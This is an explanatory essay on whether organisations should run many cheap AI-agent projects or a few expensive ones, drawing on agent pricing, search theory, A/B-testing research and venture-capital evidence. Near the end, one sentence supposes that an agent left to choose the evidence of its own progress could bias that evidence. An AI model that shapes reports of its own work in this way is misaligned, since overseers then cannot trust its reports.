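# Many Cheap AI Agents or a Few Expensive Ones: The Economics of Running Projects in Bulk

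## The choice between many small projects and a few large ones

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little or no instruction between them, by using tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. An agent asked why a shop's sales fell in March might query the sales records, find a week missing, fetch it from a backup, compare the completed records with last year's and write a report, all from one instruction. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that each human instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The study excludes unattended runs, so it probably understates how much agents do alone.

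Agents can make it much cheaper to attempt a project. An organisation that could once fund ten attempts may now be able to fund a thousand, much as cloud computing cut the cost of starting a software company. But its staff does not grow to match, so each attempt gets less of their time. The organisation therefore has to decide whether to spread its budget over many small projects or keep it for a few large ones.

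A project is one attempt at something of value, with its own goal, budget and outcome. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs at the same time. An organisation can have a large fleet but few projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest public model, describes tests in which the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, on a piece of engineering work that may have been a single project. The stake is what an organisation spends on a project before deciding whether to continue it.

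### What agent work costs at the end of 2026

Developers charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text usually shorter than a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. Finding the cost of a job means running it and counting the tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with nine sets of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model at its highest effort setting costs $26.54 and takes 44.1 minutes per task, or about $36 per hour of running time. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports a cost of $0.14 per task for a small model from Meta. These figures are averages over very mixed work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index, it gave a quarter of the weight to general question-answering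 and the rest to office work, coding and science, so a long job for an agent will often cost more than the average.

An hour of human work in American private industry cost the employer $45.65 on average in June 2025, almost 30% of it in benefits, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in *AI Agents vs Human Employees*, a guide by the software vendor Redwerk. Skilled staff cost more. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark that prices each of its tasks at what a human replacement would cost, multiplies the hourly wage by 1.3 to cover benefits and then by the hours needed. By that formula, a specialist paid $75 an hour, for example, costs $97.50 an hour.

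An hour of the most expensive public model is therefore cheaper than an hour of the average American employee. The gap per task is often larger, because agents finish many tasks faster than people do. *Buildrix* (2026) gave agents and engineers the same eight tasks in building engineering, such as predicting how many people will occupy a building the next day. An agent run took nine minutes on average and cost $0.58. The engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per task, and even eight hours at the American average comes to $365, more than 600 times as much. The agents did somewhat worse, with 79% of their runs passing every threshold, while all of the engineers' work passed. The ratio is rough because it rests on eight tasks and self-reported hours, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the engineers to be cheaper.

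The advantage is smaller in other work. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) describes a system in which agents produce robot training data in simulation, on rented processors. The first hour of data for a task costs $107 on average, and each further hour costs $81. Human operators in North America would cost about $290 an hour in labour alone. In China, however, the researchers were quoted about $117 for the full service, only slightly more than the cost of the agents' first hour.

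Failed runs cost money too. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks for other AI models, reports cost per usable task rather than per attempt. That cost ranges from $4.81 to $27.69 depending on the agent, and one agent cost 2.3 times as much as another with almost the same quality score. If attempts succeed independently at the same rate, the cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. The *Buildrix* figures give $0.58 / 0.79, or about $0.73 per success, if checking the runs costs nothing.

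None of this helps where agents cannot do the job well enough at any price. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance jobs, up from 17.9% for the previous version. The range of feasible jobs is growing quickly. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same report describes weaker results on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer, so the cost figures above are most reliable for checkable work.

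### Why one agent costs so much more than another

Fable 5.2 costs about 190 times as much per task as Muse Ember. Most of the gap comes from price, because Anthropic charges 80 times as much per token as Meta does for both input and output. The rest comes mainly from Fable 5.2 using more tokens per task. Fable 5.2 is also far more capable, scoring 65 on the Intelligence Index against Muse Ember's 36, but the cost of reaching a high score can fall sharply within one product generation. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matches the company's earlier flagship at about 15% of the cost per task.

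Many jobs do not need the strongest model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Muse Ember for steps that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data from documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reserves the expensive model for difficult, complex or long tasks and expects no noticeable benefit from it for most others. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also think many tasks are not worth its price.

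Doubling the number of steps in a run can roughly quadruple the input, because a language model keeps no memory between steps and the software around it often sends the earlier history again each time. If every step adds k tokens, then after n steps the model has processed about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens of input. For example, at 1,000 tokens per step, 100 steps come to about 5 million tokens and 200 steps to about 20 million. Developers reduce the cost by storing the repeated part and charging less for it. Anthropic's rate for stored input is $0.20 per million tokens, which cuts the input bill for those 100 steps from about $40 to about $2. Most of the tokens in a run are input. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5.2 took in about 100 tokens for every one it produced.

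Repeated attempts also add to the cost. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* attributes about 60% of the cost of an agent's task to checking and repairing work after the first draft. It also reports that the same programming task can cost 30 times as much on one run as on another, because the agent takes a different path or retries more often. A budget of $200 per project is therefore either an average that some projects will far exceed or a cap that will stop some before they finish.

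This variation helps explain why bills can disappoint buyers who have seen the low benchmark figures. In a survey that McKinsey cites, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. A Fortune (2026) story on technology firms' rising AI spending described human labour as still cheaper, and quoted a finance professor, Keith Lee, who called the situation "a short-term mismatch". Some of the spending is deliberate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $36 an hour, one researcher could run more than 25 agents around the clock for that amount.

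That person's own time is also a cost. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models a mixed team with two bills:

human cost = N × annual salary × T/52

agent cost = price per unit of work × units of work, summed over all agent roles

Here N is the number of developers and T is the number of weeks. The salaries must be paid however much the agents produce. But the agents' output depends on the developers, because in the model, a team that deploys more agents than its developers can supervise leaves some of the agents' capacity unused.

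Spending more on a model can save some human time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot on one task, in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a piece of software and were randomly assigned an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the result the others reached in eight. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that even agents with similar accuracy can require different amounts of human checking before a firm can rely on them.

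### Three choices that people confuse

An organisation choosing between many cheap agents and a few expensive ones has at least three decisions to make: how many projects to run, how capable a model to use on each, and how closely its people should watch. They could approve every action by hand, look only at the final result, or do something in between.

The number of projects a firm runs, the price of its agents and how closely it supervises them can vary independently. A firm could run a thousand projects on Fable 5.2, or one project on a thousand copies of Muse Ember. It might watch a ten-cent agent closely because that agent can issue refunds, and leave an expensive one alone for days because it can only write to a test folder. Evidence that small models fail at hard tasks is therefore a reason to buy a better model, but not by itself a reason to run fewer projects.

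When staff hours are fixed, running more projects means less supervision for each one on average. When the amount of money is fixed, it also means using cheaper models or shorter runs.

### A firm with $200,000 and 1,000 hours

All figures in this example are illustrative. A hypothetical firm has $200,000 to spend on projects and 1,000 hours of staff time for one quarter, roughly two people working full time. It is considering two plans.

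| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 1,000 |
| Money per project | $20,000 | $200 |
| Staff time per project | 100 hours | 1 hour |
| Fable 5.2 running time that the money buys, at $36 an hour | about 555 hours | about 5.5 hours |
| Muse Ember tasks that the money buys, at $0.14 each | about 143,000 | about 1,400 |

Both plans use up the same budget. The $200 pays for more than five hours of the strongest public model. The single hour of staff time is a much tighter limit, because somebody has to use it to set the goal, answer any questions, review the results and decide what to do with them. A project under Plan A gets two and a half working weeks of a person's attention for the same tasks.

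### The case for a thousand projects

Why would the firm choose Plan B? The argument for it needs six premises.

1. Agent work is most of the cost of an attempt. When agents become cheaper, attempts then become cheaper almost in step. In Plan B the agents' share is about two thirds if all the money goes to agents and a staff hour costs $97.50. A project that mainly needs laboratory time or advertising would not fit.
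2. Returns are skewed and hard to predict. A few projects, the hits, bring in most of the total return, and nobody can pick them out beforehand. More attempts then mean more chances of a hit.
3. The firm can drop failures early. If $50 is enough to expose a hopeless project, the other $150 can go to a better one.
4. The firm can recognise winners cheaply. Some test, person or model can sort a thousand results at a cost that is small beside the cost of producing them.
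5. Projects need little supervision. An hour each is enough, and the 99 hours that a project loses in the move from Plan A to Plan B would have added little to its outcome.
6. A failed project loses only its stake. The worst that can happen is that $200 and an hour are gone, with no damaged customer data, no lawsuit and no harm to anyone outside the firm.

If all six premises hold, Plan B should earn more than Plan A from the same money and hours. Cheap attempts and skewed returns make it worth trying more things, while early stopping moves money away from the ones that fail. If hits are easy to recognize, the firm can turn them into income; otherwise, the best of the thousand results may go unused because nobody has time to review it. The premises about supervision and losses allow the firm to treat $200 and one hour as all that a project requires, and to multiply both by a thousand without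 adding anything for what might go wrong.

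## When one more cheap attempt is worth its cost

Plan B depends heavily on the premise that a few unpredictable projects will bring in most of the money. Since the 1950s, economists have studied a narrower version of the problem, in which a buyer needs one good design and must decide how many to pay for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation memo, Nelson (1959) considered rival designs for US Air Force systems. He found the case for parallel work clearest when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which design is best and when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. In his account, the strategy also depends on the first stages of work removing much of the uncertainty.

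The arithmetic is simple if the buyer needs only one success. Say a success is worth V, and each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p. Attempt number n helps only if all the earlier ones have failed, so it adds

p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) × V

and is worth buying while that exceeds c. Take an illustrative prize of $500,000. If a $20,000 project succeeds 20% of the time, the eighth attempt adds about $21,000 and the ninth about $16,800, so the buyer should stop at eight. If a $200 project succeeds 0.2% of the time, the buyer should stop at 804. The two programmes cost almost the same, about $160,000. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. There is a floor, though. With a $500,000 prize, a $200 attempt whose chance is below 0.04% is not worth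 making even once.

Martin Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the case in which the options differ and the buyer can stop at any time. He pictured a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a prize X, and at the end the buyer keeps the best prize found. Each box has a reservation value z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Each box has a value z such that a buyer who already holds a prize worth z gains nothing on average by opening it. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best prize in hand is worth more than the z of every box still closed.

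This can put a long shot ahead of a safe project with a higher average. Suppose two boxes each cost $200 to open. One certainly contains $1,000, so its z is $800. The other has a 0.5% chance of containing $100,000 and is otherwise empty. Its average prize is $500, but its z is $60,000, so the buyer should open it first and can still open the safe box if it is empty.

### How the best result grows with the number of attempts

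When only the best result counts, the value of more attempts depends on how often extreme results occur. The best of N independent attempts usually lies near the level that one attempt in N exceeds. Finding that level gives the growth rate for each kind of distribution:

- For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding x standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x ≈ √(2 log N).
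- For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the chance is e^(−x), so x = log N.
- For a fat tail of index a, the chance falls like x^(−a), so x grows like N^(1/a). A lower index means a fatter tail.

If results follow a normal distribution, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 raises the expected best result from 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average, about 2.1 times as far. The expected best grows about 2.6 times for an exponential distribution and about 21.5 times for a fat-tailed distribution with a = 1.5. The table shows the expected best as a multiple of an average project's return, using the Pareto distribution, the simplest with a fat tail.

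| Returns | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Added by the 1,000th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.9 | 7.5 | 0.001 |
| Fat tail, a = 3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.003 |
| Fat tail, a = 1.5 | 4.2 | 89 | 0.06 |

For example, if the average project returns $10,000, the thousandth attempt adds $10 in the exponential case and about $600 in the fattest-tailed one. If each attempt costs $200, the thousandth is worth running only in the fattest-tailed case.

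If the firm can use only its best result and returns are exponential, Plan B keeps its advantage only while a small project typically returns more than 1/2.6, or about 39%, of what a large one does. With a = 1.5, the minimum is about 5%.

The answer is very sensitive to a. Suppose the firm has an endless supply of identical projects, which still return $10,000 on average and cost $200 each. Under Weitzman's rule, if returns are exponential, the firm should stop once it has a result worth about $39,000, which takes 50 attempts on average. With a fat tail of index 2, it should hold out for $125,000, which takes 625 attempts. With index 1.5, it should hold out for $3.7 million, which takes about 37,000, far more than the firm can afford. All three cases have the same average return, and 50 past results would give the firm little evidence of which one it is in.

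### When the firm can keep every hit

A firm with a thousand different products can usually keep more than one of them, so it should compare the plans' expected totals. If a large project succeeds 20% of the time, Plan A produces two hits on average. Plan B matches that if a small project succeeds 0.2% of the time and its hits are worth as much. The chance of ending the quarter with no hit is also similar, about 11% under Plan A and 14% under Plan B. These two percentages assume that projects succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of projects run on the same model.

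At the break-even success rate of one in 500, each dollar and each hour is as productive as in a large project, because a small project has one hundredth of the money and one hundredth of the staff time. Suppose the success rate is proportional to the project's budget raised to a power k. With k = 0.5, cutting the budget by a factor of 100 lowers the success rate from 20% to 2%, and Plan B produces 20 hits. With k = 1.5, the rate falls to 0.02%, and Plan B produces 0.2 hits on average, with an 82% chance of producing none.

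The last $10,000 of a large project may go on polish that adds little, which would favour small projects, but large projects would have the advantage if a half-finished product is worth nothing. Smaller budgets can also produce smaller hits. If a hit from a $200 project is worth half as much as one from a $20,000 project, the small project's break-even success rate doubles to 0.4%.

When the firm can keep every success, twice as many equally valuable successes are worth twice as much, whether or not the distribution has fat tails. The shape of the distribution does matter when the firm has to find out which projects are good, because a small budget also buys less information.

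### Bing's search experiments

In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied that problem with data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the existing version of a product or a changed one, then compares the results. A company with a fixed number of users can run large, precise tests of a few ideas or small, noisy tests of many.

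In their model, the firm has a stock of ideas, each with an unknown quality Δ. The qualities are independent draws from a known distribution. A test on n users produces an estimate equal to Δ plus a random error with variance σ²/n. The firm divides its users among the ideas, looks at the estimates and implements as many ideas as it likes. Its payoff is the sum of their true qualities, so it should implement an idea whenever the expected quality, given the test result, is positive. If the average idea does slight harm, as at Bing, an untested idea is worth nothing to the firm. A test is then worth

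f(n) = E[max(expected quality after the test, 0)]

When the distribution of ideas' effects has thin tails, a tiny test is nearly useless. Almost every idea has a small effect, and the result is too noisy to justify implementing an idea that probably does harm. Doubling the size of a small test more than doubles its value, which favours a few large tests. When the tails are very fat, most of the value lies in rare ideas with effects so large that even a noisy test reveals them. Adding users to each test mainly helps find modest improvements, which add little to the total, so it is better to test more ideas.

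The dividing line is a tail index of 3. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an early draft of the paper, explain why with a short calculation. A firm that runs small tests might implement only ideas that score several standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true quality is above, say, 7σ/√n. With a fat tail of index a, the density of ideas of quality δ falls like δ^(−(a + 1)), so the total value of the ideas it catches is proportional to

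∫ δ × δ^(−(a + 1)) dδ, from 7σ/√n upwards

which is proportional to n^((a − 1)/2). The exponent is below 1 when a is below 3, and the value of a test then grows more slowly than its size.

If we replace one test with a hundred tests, each a hundredth of the size, then by this formula each small test keeps 0.1% of the large test's value if a = 4, 1% if a = 3 and 10% if a = 2. Together, the small tests are therefore worth less than the large one if a = 4, the same if a = 3 and more if a = 2. The formula leaves out some slowly changing terms and applies only to tests much smaller than a precise answer would need. Even Bing's tests, which averaged about 20 million users, were small in this sense because most of the effects were tiny.

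The 2018 draft started from 1,505 Bing experiments, after the researchers had removed those with signs of technical problems. Such problems can produce a few huge false effects and make a thin tail look fat. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.525%, about 24 times that. Engineers valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimated tail index for this measure was 1.15, far below 3. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues gave a later estimate of about 1.31 in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019). At that index, a test a hundredth of the size would keep almost half the value of the full-size test.

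*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the study than the 2018 draft. According to the newsletter, the top 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of Bing's historical gains, and testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise productivity by 17.05%, compared with 18.49% in the draft. The simple formula gives nearly the same answers, 18.4% for an index of 1.15 and 16.7% for 1.31. So the result doesn't depend much on the finer details of the model, though it does depend on the extra ideas being as good as the existing ones.

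The evidence for fat tails is fairly strong for this kind of product. The 2019 overview cites similar findings from Facebook and eBay. But the 2018 draft also found tail indices of about 4 and 3.8 for two measures of long-run user engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important. Under the model's rule, tests of those outcomes should stay large. The same ideas, tested at the same company, can have fat-tailed effects on what users do this week and thin-tailed effects on whether they keep using the product. A firm that scores its thousand projects by early clicks could therefore find many hits that make little difference to its business.

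The Bing model also assumes that engineers have already built the feature, so a smaller test only measures it less precisely. Under Plan B, the smaller budget also has to pay for building the product. The research supports spending less to find out whether a product is good, but it doesn't show that a product built for $200 will be as good as one built for $20,000.

### The smallest project worth running

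Thin tails imply a minimum workable size for each attempt, below which it produces too little to be worth running, but they don't imply that a firm should run only a handful of projects. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for the value of a test when quality follows a normal distribution. Its example is a chain with 1,000 business units. The average idea would reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and results vary widely between units.

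Suppose the chain has plenty of such ideas, that testing is free and that the gains add up. The formula then gives these expected totals for different ways of dividing the 1,000 units:

| Tests | Units in each | Expected gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.6% |
| 26 | about 38 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | practically zero |

Splitting the budget helps a great deal at first, but splitting it too far destroys nearly all the value, because a test on one unit provides too little evidence to outweigh the firm's well-founded expectation that an idea will fail. The best test size maximizes value per unit, f(n)/n. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) proves that this rule holds generally for normal distributions, as long as the firm has enough ideas to use up its budget.

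They applied the model to Netflix, where the distributions they fitted to past experiments were normal. The best number of tests was still several orders of magnitude higher than the number the company was running, because a typical Netflix test, with several million users, was far above the minimum workable size. Adding a substantial fixed cost to each test reduced the best number, but it stayed at least several times the current one. When the company could implement only one of the tested ideas, the best number was much smaller.

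Schmit, Shah and Johari (2019), in *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-Rich Regime*, reached a related conclusion for firms with many ideas and scarce data. Under what they call the "paradox of power", very reliable tests can waste data that the firm could have used to test other ideas. So companies that insist on certainty about each idea probably test too few, even where tails are thin. But the best size is not necessarily the smallest the technology allows.

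The minimum for a project run by agents depends on the work. A job that needs ten hours of Fable 5.2 costs $360 at the average rate, and stopping at $200 may leave the firm with nothing usable. The $200,000 would pay for 555 such projects, but if each also needs three hours of staff time to define the goal and review the result, the firm's 1,000 staff hours cover only 333. Setting up data access or legal review can raise the minimum further, because those costs are often the same for small and large projects. A $50 setup cost is 25% of a $200 budget but 0.25% of a $20,000 one.

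Cheaper agents lower some of these costs, so the minimum should fall over time. But they don't shorten the wait for a project that needs six months for customers to renew their contracts.

### Learning from one attempt to the next

The best-of-N arithmetic, the Bing model and Weitzman's problem all treat projects as independent, but the result of one real project often helps predict the results of others. If the first 50 attempts to sell a product to dentists fail because dentists cannot change their software, the next 50 should target a different kind of customer. A firm that launches all thousand projects in the same week cannot use early results to choose later projects.

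Suppose the firm runs 500 small projects first, at a success rate of 0.2%, and studying the results doubles the rate for the other 500. It can then expect three hits instead of two, with one from the first half and two from the second. The gain is large, but under Plan B every staff hour already goes to running projects, so the firm would have to drop some of them to make time to study the results.

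A team that spends 100 hours on one product can change direction many times, using what it has learned so far. This advantage of large projects may be the main reason Plan A's success rate is as high as 20%. If so, splitting the project into a hundred independent pieces would make the money less productive, because no piece could build on what the others learned.

When the buyer needs only one success, running attempts one at a time also saves money. With a 20% success rate and a limit of ten attempts, a buyer who stops at the first success makes 4.5 attempts on average. With a 0.2% success rate and a limit of a thousand, the average is about 430. Working in sequence takes longer, so firms often compromise by running attempts in batches. Scherer found that combining parallel and sequential work raises profits. His result concerns rival approaches to the same goal, so it may understate the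 benefit when early projects show which goals are worth pursuing.

A firm that can rank its ideas even roughly will try the best ones first, in line with Weitzman's rule, so its thousandth idea will be worse than its tenth. Agents can suggest more ideas, but the relevant success rate is that of the last idea added. If the first 100 small projects succeed 1% of the time and the other 900 succeed 0.05% of the time, all 1,000 produce about 1.5 hits on average, and the first 100 produce one of those for a tenth of the total cost.

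### False winners

Finding two hits among a thousand projects is much harder than finding two among ten. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi calculated what share of statistically significant results are real at different success rates. If a third of ideas work, the average across a set of Microsoft experiments, 89% of apparent winners are real, but if only one in 500 works, 3.1% are.

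Plan B breaks even at a success rate of one in 500. Suppose a test catches 80% of real hits and wrongly passes 5% of failures, rates that reproduce Kohavi's figures. At that success rate, the test passes an average of 1.6 real hits and about 50 failures from Plan B's 1,000 projects, compared with the same 1.6 real hits and only 0.4 failures from Plan A. The firm therefore has about 52 candidates to examine under Plan B and two under Plan A. At five hours each, examining the 52 takes 260 hours, more than a quarter of the staff time available.

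The firm can test the survivors again. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, about 2.5 false winners and 1.3 real ones remain. Each round removes failures but also discards some real hits. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) treats these losses as especially harmful in early screening, because the firm may give up a valuable idea too soon. Plan B starts with only two hits on average, so each one it discards is a large share of the total.

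Small samples also cause problems when the data are skewed. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real data on how many videos people published on an online platform, with 100 users in one group and 1,000 in the other. The standard test statistic did not follow the normal curve used to calculate its error rates. A test that is supposed to pass 5% of failures may then pass a different share. If it passed 8%, the number of false winners among 1,000 failing projects would rise from 50 to 80.

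Winners from small tests also tend to look better than they are, because an estimate usually needs some luck to reach the threshold. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks on a website by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison with much larger tests and found little or no effect (*Power Analysis is Essential*, 2026). A firm that picks the best of a thousand noisy results should likewise expect the true effect to be smaller than the measured one.

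Fat tails make it easier to decide which results to act on. With Bing's distribution, a result slightly above average is probably luck, while a huge one is probably real. In a 2019 overview, Azevedo and his co-authors calculated the threshold a result should reach before the firm acts on it. If implementing an idea costs nothing, the threshold is only 0.47 standard errors above zero. It rises to 2.39 if implementation costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth, and to only 3.61 at five times that cost. A true outlier will usually exceed all three thresholds, so a firm looking for very large gains can set a strict standard and lose little of the total value.

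That works when a project's outcome is a number such as clicks or sales. If the thousand projects produce research reports or product designs, there may be no standard error to compare them with, and a person may have to read each promising one to find out whether it is good.

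## Venture capital after starting a company became cheap

Plan B works only if the firm can drop a bad project after spending $50 and put the other $150 into a better one. The closest precedent is venture capital, where investors back young companies knowing that most will fail. In 2006, it suddenly became much cheaper to start some kinds of company but not others.

Venture investors rarely provide all the money a company will need up front. The first round might pay for building a prototype and finding a few customers, and the investor uses the results to decide whether to fund a second. The right to stop there and save the cost of later rounds is called the abandonment option. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, describes such funding as a series of experiments that show whether a venture is viable.

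### What the right to stop is worth

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, use a simple model with two rounds:

- X is the cost of the first round and Y is the cost of the second.
- p1 is the chance that the company passes the first stage.
- pS is the chance that a company succeeds in the end if it passed the first stage, and pF is the chance if it didn't.
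- V is the value of a success, which the founder and the investor share. A failure is worth nothing.

The first stage is only useful if it can change the investor's mind. So the model assumes that the second round is worth paying for after good news (pS × V > Y) but not after bad news (pF × V < Y). A company that passes is then worth pS × V − Y before the second round. The investor pays X whether or not the company passes, so the first round is worth funding only if

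p1 ≥ X / (pS × V − Y)

In their example, a success is worth $100 million, the second round costs $10 million, and a company that passes the first round has a 40% chance of success (pS). Such a company is worth 0.4 × $100 million − $10 million, or $30 million. If the first round costs $4 million, a company needs at least a 4/30, or 13.3%, chance of passing to be worth funding. If the first round costs $2 million, the threshold falls to 6.7%, so companies with a chance between 6.7% and 13.3% become worth funding too.

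In the same example, suppose a company has a 20% chance of passing the first stage and is certain to fail otherwise. An investor who had to commit the full $14 million at the start would lose $6 million on average, while one who could stop after the first $4 million would gain $2 million. The option to stop is therefore worth $8 million, because it saves the $10 million second round 80% of the time. That value doesn't depend on X, so a cheaper first round lets the investor buy the same option for less.

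Delaying a cost can help almost as much as removing it. Suppose the company saves $2 million in the first round by renting servers but has to spend $2 million more in the second. The threshold is then 2/28, or 7.1%, because the investor pays the extra $2 million only for companies that pass.

The newly funded companies could be long shots, with a lower chance of passing but the same value if they do, or they could be worse companies. Valuations help distinguish the two. In the example, a company with a 20% chance of passing is worth $6 million after its first round and $30 million once it passes, a fivefold rise. With a 10% chance, the rise is tenfold. So if the new companies are long shots, more companies should fail, and the survivors' valuations should rise more.

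### What happened after 2006

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006. Before then, a web company had to buy enough hardware to handle the demand it would face if it succeeded, even though it probably wouldn't. Ewens and his co-authors compared industries that could use the new service, such as software and online retail, with industries that had little use for it, such as drug development and semiconductors. Their data covered 8,961 American companies that received a first early-stage round of funding between 2002 and 2010. The table shows how the first group of industries changed after 2005 relative to the second, except where it gives figures for both.

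| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Size of the first round | 15% to 27% smaller |
| Companies receiving a first round each year | from about 375 to over 700 (other industries: from about 350 to 450) |
| Chance that an investor took a board seat | 5 to 6 percentage points lower* |
| Chance of a later round or a sale | 5 points lower* |
| Chance of failure | 5 points higher* |
| Rise in value from the first round to the second | 15% to 20% larger |

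\* Among investors with at least three deals before 2006. Across all investors, these changes were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Established investors changed their behaviour, so new investors can't explain the whole shift. They also backed founders who were slightly younger and less likely to have started a company before. By the third year, surviving companies in the exposed industries had raised as much money as those in other industries, which suggests the cloud made it cheaper to start a company but not to run a large one.

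The model predicts this combination of more failures and bigger jumps in value for long shots. The evidence on valuations is thinner than the rest, because the researchers had the necessary figures for only 1,066 companies. To check rival explanations, they left out 2009, the main year of the financial crisis for venture capital, and, separately, companies connected with smartphone apps. The results held both times. The effects became insignificant when they moved the supposed date of the shock by a year.

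This is good evidence that experienced investors respond to lower startup costs by making more, smaller bets and dropping more of them. It is much weaker evidence that this strategy is more profitable, since the study doesn't measure the overall returns of the investors who switched. The change was also modest compared with Plan B, which cuts the budget per project by 99%. First rounds shrank by roughly a fifth, and the number of companies about doubled.

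### Why investors supervised less

Cheaper servers cut the cost of starting a company, but they did not give investors more time. A partner at a venture firm can sit on only so many boards, so one who backs twice as many companies has to supervise each one less or not supervise some at all.

Long shots also gain less from early supervision. Suppose a board seat during the first stage costs $500,000 of a partner's time and raises the company's chance of passing by a tenth. With the earlier figures, raising a 20% chance to 22% is worth $600,000, which is more than the seat costs, but raising an 8% chance to 8.8% is worth only $240,000. Once the long shot has passed, though, raising its chance of final success from 40% to 44% is worth $4 million. The investor should therefore wait to see which companies pass and then supervise those closely. By the same reasoning, a firm under Plan B should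 spend a few minutes on each project at first and save most of its hours for the survivors.

Investors therefore gave less help to founders who were, on average, less experienced. Accelerators partly filled the gap. These are fixed-length programmes that take in start-ups in groups, provide teaching and mentoring, and end with a public pitch to investors. The first, Y Combinator, began in 2005, and by the time of the study, estimates of the number of accelerators ranged from 300 to more than 2,000. Ewens and colleagues cite research on one prominent accelerator in which mentoring played the main role and the money itself had little direct effect.

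Accelerators are cheaper than board seats because one mentor can teach a whole group at once. A firm with many similar projects could similarly write one good set of instructions and tests for all of them. That helps with mistakes that many projects share, but less with a problem specific to one project. A board member who stays with a company for years has a better chance of noticing that kind of problem.

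### Ideas that are slow to test

Ewens and colleagues argue that the new approach moved venture capital towards ideas whose prospects investors can test quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies such as renewable energy and cancer treatments. The shift was relative, since the number of companies funded in the unexposed industries still rose, and the researchers found no sign that the boom elsewhere had crowded them out.

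Their model can show why slow ideas lose. Take an idea with an 8% chance of ending up worth $100 million, and again let the second round cost $10 million. Suppose the first stage never rejects an eventual success:

- If it passes one company in five, each survivor has a 40% chance, and the first stage is worth up to $6 million.
- If it passes half of the companies, each survivor has a 16% chance, and the first stage is worth up to $3 million.
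- If it passes everyone, the investor learns nothing and shouldn't fund the idea at all.

The idea is equally good in all three cases. A firm that drops any project that looks bad after $50 of spending will likewise drift towards projects that can look good that early. For $50, an agent can find out whether a program runs or whether anyone clicks on an advertisement, but not whether a new coating will survive five winters.

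Founders can also influence the early results that investors judge them on. *Entrepreneurial Experimentation Design for Venture Finance* models founders who choose the sample size and the range of measures in their own tests to persuade investors. A firm that lets an agent choose the evidence of its own progress risks the same problem, and would do better to set the test before the project starts.

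### What early stopping would do for Plan B

Suppose the firm spends $50 on every project, then checks them and stops 80%. The average cost falls from $200 to $80, so the firm's $200,000 pays for 2,500 starts instead of 1,000. At a success rate of 0.2%, that means an average of five hits instead of two. The check could wrongly discard three of the five and Plan B would still do as well as before, provided the extra 1,500 ideas are as good as the first 1,000.

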